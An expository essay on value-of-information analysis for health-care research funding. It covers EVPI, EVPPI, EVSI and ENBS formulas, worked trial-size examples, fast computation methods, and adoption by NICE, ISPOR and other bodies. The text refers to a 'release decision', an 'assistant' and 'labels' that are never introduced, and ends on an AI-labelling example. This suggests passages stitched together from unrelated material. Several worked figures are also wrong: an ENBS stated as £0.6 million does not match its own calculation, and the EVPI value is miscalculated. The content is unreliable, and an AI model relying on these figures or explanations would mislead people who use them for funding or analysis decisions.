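Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that significance tests don't show which treatment a health service should adopt or whether it should fund more research. The service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, even if its advantage isn't statistically significant, and decide separately whether to fund more research, based on the value of information. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* defines net monetary benefit as E × λ − C, where E is the health effect, λ is the most the payer will spend on one unit of it, and C is the cost. The usual unit of health effect is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in full health.

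Suppose a new treatment's net benefit is £500 per patient higher than the old one's, with a standard error of £400. With a flat prior, the probability that the new treatment is better is 89%, and staying with the old one gives up £500 per patient on average. The health service should therefore switch, even though the difference isn't significant by the usual test (p = 0.21).

When the uncertainty is normal, the value of resolving it completely has a simple formula. If m is the size of the expected advantage, s its standard error and z = m/s, then

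EVPI = s × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. Here it comes to about £20 per patient. That is small next to £500, but it could pay for a trial if enough patients benefit.

The treatment with the highest expected benefit can even be one that is probably not the best. Fenwick and colleagues compare three treatments in five equally likely scenarios. One treatment has the highest average, 13 units of net health benefit, although another treatment is better in three of the five scenarios. Choosing the best treatment in every scenario would yield an average of 15, so perfect information is worth 2 units per patient. The 60% chance of error isn't enough to calculate this value, because it leaves out how much benefit is lost with each error.

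The rule needs an exception when a decision is hard to reverse. If a hospital has to buy equipment it can't resell, adopting now gives up the option of waiting for better evidence. Wide adoption can also make it harder to run the trial. In either case, a payer can cover the treatment only for patients in a study, but everyone else then has to wait for a treatment that is probably better. The rule also assumes the payer is risk-neutral, which some economists dispute.

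### Which uncertainty is worth resolving?

The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the value of learning one parameter, or one group of parameters, exactly. If ψ stands for those parameters and θ for all of them,

EVPPI(ψ) = E_ψ[maxₐ E(u(a, θ) | ψ)] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from learning some parameters, ψ, exactly before choosing the best option, while the other parameters remain uncertain. A study that informs only ψ can't be worth more than its EVPPI. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information using Efficient Nested Monte Carlo* (2017) points out that a low EVPPI therefore rules out such a study before anyone has designed it.

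A very uncertain parameter can have an EVPPI of zero. If nobody knows what a hospital bed costs, but both treatments need the same number of bed days, learning the cost can't change the choice.

The EVPPI for several parameters together also isn't always the sum of their individual EVPPIs. Suppose a new treatment has an expected advantage of £300 per patient. Its effectiveness and its side effects could each independently raise or lower that figure by £200, with equal probability. Learning either one alone leaves the expected advantage at £100 or £500, so the decision stays the same and the EVPPI is 0. But there is a one-in-four chance that both turn out badly, which would turn the advantage into a loss of £100. Learning both would allow that loss to be avoided, so it is worth £25 per patient. As with the two reviews in the release decision, the two facts have value only together. Fenwick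 and colleagues therefore recommend calculating EVPPI for all the parameters that one study would inform.

### Counting the patients

A trial has a cost for the whole study, while the values so far are per patient. Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, scale up with

population value = value per patient × Σₜ Iₜ/(1 + d)ᵗ

where Iₜ is the number of patients who face the decision in year t and d is the discount rate. The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) is the population EVSI minus the cost of the study. That cost includes any harm to participants who receive the worse treatment during the trial.

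Suppose a trial has an EVSI of £5 per patient, the decision affects 40,000 patients a year for 8 years, and the trial costs £1 million. Without discounting, its ENBS is £5 × 40,000 × 8 − £1 million = £0.6 million. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions about patients and time.

| Patients a year | Years the decision lasts | When results arrive | ENBS, undiscounted | ENBS, discounted at 3.5% |
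|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 8 | at once | +£0.60 million | +£0.42 million |
| 40,000 | 8 | after 3 years | 0 | −£0.16 million |
| 40,000 | 5 | at once | 0 | −£0.07 million |
| 20,000 | 8 | at once | −£0.20 million | −£0.29 million |
| 40,000 | 20 | at once | +£3.00 million | +£1.94 million |

The trial's quality is the same in every row. It breaks even at 200,000 patients, so it costs more than it is worth under any assumption that puts the number of patients below that.

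Researchers can also use ENBS to choose the size of a trial. Suppose the existing evidence on the treatment with the £500 advantage and the £400 standard error is equivalent to data from 100 patients. A new trial with N patients is then expected to resolve a share N/(N + 100) of the variance. EVSI can be calculated with the formula for EVPI by multiplying s by the square root of that share. Suppose also that the trial costs £450,000 plus £5,000 per patient, and that the decision again affects 320,000 patients.

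| Participants | EVSI per patient | Cost of trial | ENBS, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £0.05 | £0.55 million | −£0.5 million |
| 110 | £5.0 | £1.00 million | +£0.6 million |
| 300 | £11.5 | £1.95 million | +£1.7 million |
| 900 | £16.6 | £4.95 million | +£0.4 million |

The £5 trial is worth running, but one with 300 patients is worth about three times as much after costs. The smallest trial is nearly worthless because results from 20 patients can hardly ever reverse the choice.

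### Shortening the calculation

Most medical models have no such formula. They may follow simulated patients through years of illness, and the model has to be run to find out what a given set of parameters implies. The direct way to compute EVSI is nested simulation. An outer loop draws possible true parameter values and simulates a trial for each. For every simulated trial, an inner loop draws parameters from the posterior and runs the model on each draw to find the best treatment. With 5,000 draws in each loop, this takes 25 million runs, or 29 days if each run takes a tenth of a second.

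Using too few draws in the inner loop biases the estimated value of a trial upward. Suppose two treatments had the same expected benefit whatever the trial found, so that the trial was worth nothing. With few inner draws, one treatment would look better by luck in each simulated trial, and picking the higher average every time would make the trial seem valuable. The same error inflates the score of the best of several checkpoints.

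Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013), in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, replace the inner loop with a regression. The analyst runs the model once for each of several thousand parameter draws, simulates one trial per draw, and reduces each trial's data to a summary, such as the difference in recovery rates. The analyst then fits a flexible curve that predicts net benefit from that summary. The height of the curve at a given trial result estimates the expected net benefit after seeing that result, so the analyst can identify the best treatment for every simulated trial. The method requires a short summary of the data and a reasonably smooth relationship between that summary and net benefit.

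*Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* used the regression method to compare 24 designs for a trial of an online program for keeping weight off. The comparison used 3,000 parameter draws. Nested simulation with 3,000 draws in each loop would have taken 216 million model runs for the 24 designs.

Importance sampling also reuses the original draws. For each simulated trial, it gives the most weight to the draws that make the trial's data most likely, and the weighted average estimates the posterior mean. It needs no further model runs, but it must calculate many likelihoods. If the trial is large, a few draws may get nearly all the weight, which makes the estimate unstable.

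Moment matching keeps the nested simulation but runs it for only 30 to 50 simulated trials, which is enough to estimate how much uncertainty the trial would remove. The method then shrinks the original distribution of net benefits toward its mean until its spread equals the expected spread of the posterior means. A fourth method, the Gaussian approximation, calculates the spread using the factor N/(N + N₀), where N₀ is the number of observations the prior is equivalent to. In the trial-size example, N₀ was 100. A Beta(2,8) prior, for example, is equivalent to ten observations (Li, Jalal and Heath, 2025, *A Nonparametric Approach for Estimating the Effective Sample Size in Gaussian Approximation*).

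Moment matching can greatly reduce the number of model runs. In one test in *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information across Different Sample Sizes* (2018), nested simulation used 1 billion model evaluations for each trial size, while moment matching used 500,000 for all sizes together. *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (2021) found that moment matching needed 100 times fewer model runs for the same accuracy but was only 6 to 60 times faster, partly because fitting a regression took about two seconds however fast the model ran.

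*Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (Heath, Kunst and colleagues, 2019) is the broadest comparison, and tested all four methods on three published models. One concerned a chemotherapy trial with 150 patients per arm and six outcomes, another a study of chronic pain with missing data, and the third an observational study. The fast methods took minutes or hours and gave similar estimates to nested simulation, which took weeks. Several of the methods' developers took part, but they checked the results against nested simulation, the standard method. The agreement shows that the fast methods' arithmetic is right, but is not evidence that the medical models or their priors are correct.

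### What health services and funders did with it

In 2013, Strong and colleagues blamed the computing burden for the small number of published EVSI analyses. That obstacle has mostly gone, but decision-makers' use of these analyses has grown slowly.

The UK tried the method early. According to the University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, the national health technology assessment program paid £30,000 in 2003 for a pilot on setting research priorities. NICE, which decides which treatments the National Health Service should offer, funded another in 2004. NICE's 2008 methods guide required companies to model uncertainty with probability distributions and advised using value-of-information analysis to inform NICE's research recommendations. The 2013 guide kept both provisions and drew on York's work for deciding when to restrict a treatment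 to patients in research.

Fenwick and colleagues cite US pilots in cancer genomics and in comparative-effectiveness research, which compares existing treatments. They also cite a system for ranking proposals in real time at SWOG, a large US cancer trials group. York reports that value-of-information principles were informing how the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute set priorities for an initial $3.8 billion.

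York submitted this account as evidence of its own influence, and most of it describes guidelines, workshops and procedures. It does not identify a trial that a funder approved or rejected because of the trial's ENBS. The pilots are therefore better evidence that analysts can do the calculations than that funders make better choices with them.

Elsewhere, funders mostly relied on judgment. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, found that experts and other interested parties usually set research priorities by consensus, and warned that special interests could influence the result. In 2020, a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, published the two reports by Fenwick and colleagues and Rothery and colleagues to make the method easier to use. Their procedure starts with the calculation that takes the least work, the population EVPI. If it is below the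 cost of research, the analyst stops. Otherwise the analyst calculates EVPPI to find what to study, then EVSI and ENBS to compare designs.

Four years later, *A Roadmap to the Use of Value of Information Analysis*, by Grimm, Glynn and colleagues, examined Australia, Canada, England and Wales, the Netherlands and Norway. As of October 2024, only the Netherlands required the analysis when a company asks for a treatment to be covered, while England had still not made it a requirement sixteen years after recommending it.

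More recent publications also show interest in value-of-information analysis but limited use of it. A systematic review, *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, found only three studies. Under Portugal's new guide, described in *Revised methods guide for economic evaluation studies of health technologies in Portugal*, companies are asked to list further evidence that could help at the next review of a treatment. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* applies value-of-information analysis to 53 ways of recruiting trial participants and 51 ways of keeping them. It measures value in participants gained or lost per 1,000, which avoids putting a price on the outcome.

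Fenwick and colleagues attribute the limited uptake of value-of-information analysis partly to its reputation for being complex, slow and hard to interpret, and partly to a shortage of people who can do it. Grimm and colleagues also found that attitudes and the way agencies run their reviews were obstacles.

The body that pays for treatments often doesn't fund trials, so it may find that a study is worthwhile but be unable to commission it. The standard calculation also assumes that doctors will follow the result. If they ignore treatments that lack a statistically significant trial result, adopting one on its expected net benefit won't achieve the full gain, and a new trial may be valuable mainly because it persuades them. Fenwick and colleagues recommend valuing persuasion separately, since a trial may not be the cheapest way to change what doctors do.

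### Priors, models and future decisions

When data are scarce, analysts ask experts for probability distributions. If they instead leave out a parameter because nobody has data on it, they in effect treat its value as certain, which makes research on it look worthless. Overconfident estimates also make research look less valuable. In the example with the £500 advantage, reducing the standard error from £400 to £200 cuts EVPI from £20 to £0.40 per patient. For 320,000 patients, the most that any research could be worth falls from £6.5 million to £0.13 million. A team that is too sure of its assistant would also underestimate the value of labels.

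Rothery and colleagues say that analysts often ignore uncertainty about the model's structure, which is equivalent to assuming that the model is perfect. They recommend including this uncertainty, for example by averaging several plausible models, although no model can include a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. In labeling, the equivalent is the release decision's assumption that reviewers make independent mistakes.

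Assumptions about the treatment can matter as much. One study in the cell-therapy review evaluated a leukemia treatment for about six children a year in Ireland. The study estimated a population EVPI of €314,455 in its main analysis and €1,149,810 when it varied the cost of acquiring the treatment. With either estimate, an expensive trial might not be worthwhile for Ireland alone, but it could be if it also informed decisions in other countries.

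The number of future decisions is often the weakest input. A new drug or a price cut can make a trial's result irrelevant sooner than expected. Fenwick and colleagues note that published studies tend to use time horizons of one year and 10 to 20 years without clear justification. *Image-guided navigation for locally advanced primary and locally recurrent rectal cancer* used 10 years, while *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients* used 5.

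An AI model may be used for a much shorter time than a drug. Suppose a company spends £6,000 on 300 expert labels, which are expected to lead to a choice of assistant worth 0.1 pence more per answer. The company would recover that cost after six million answers. If it replaces the assistant after two million answers, it loses £4,000, unless the labels also help it choose the successor.
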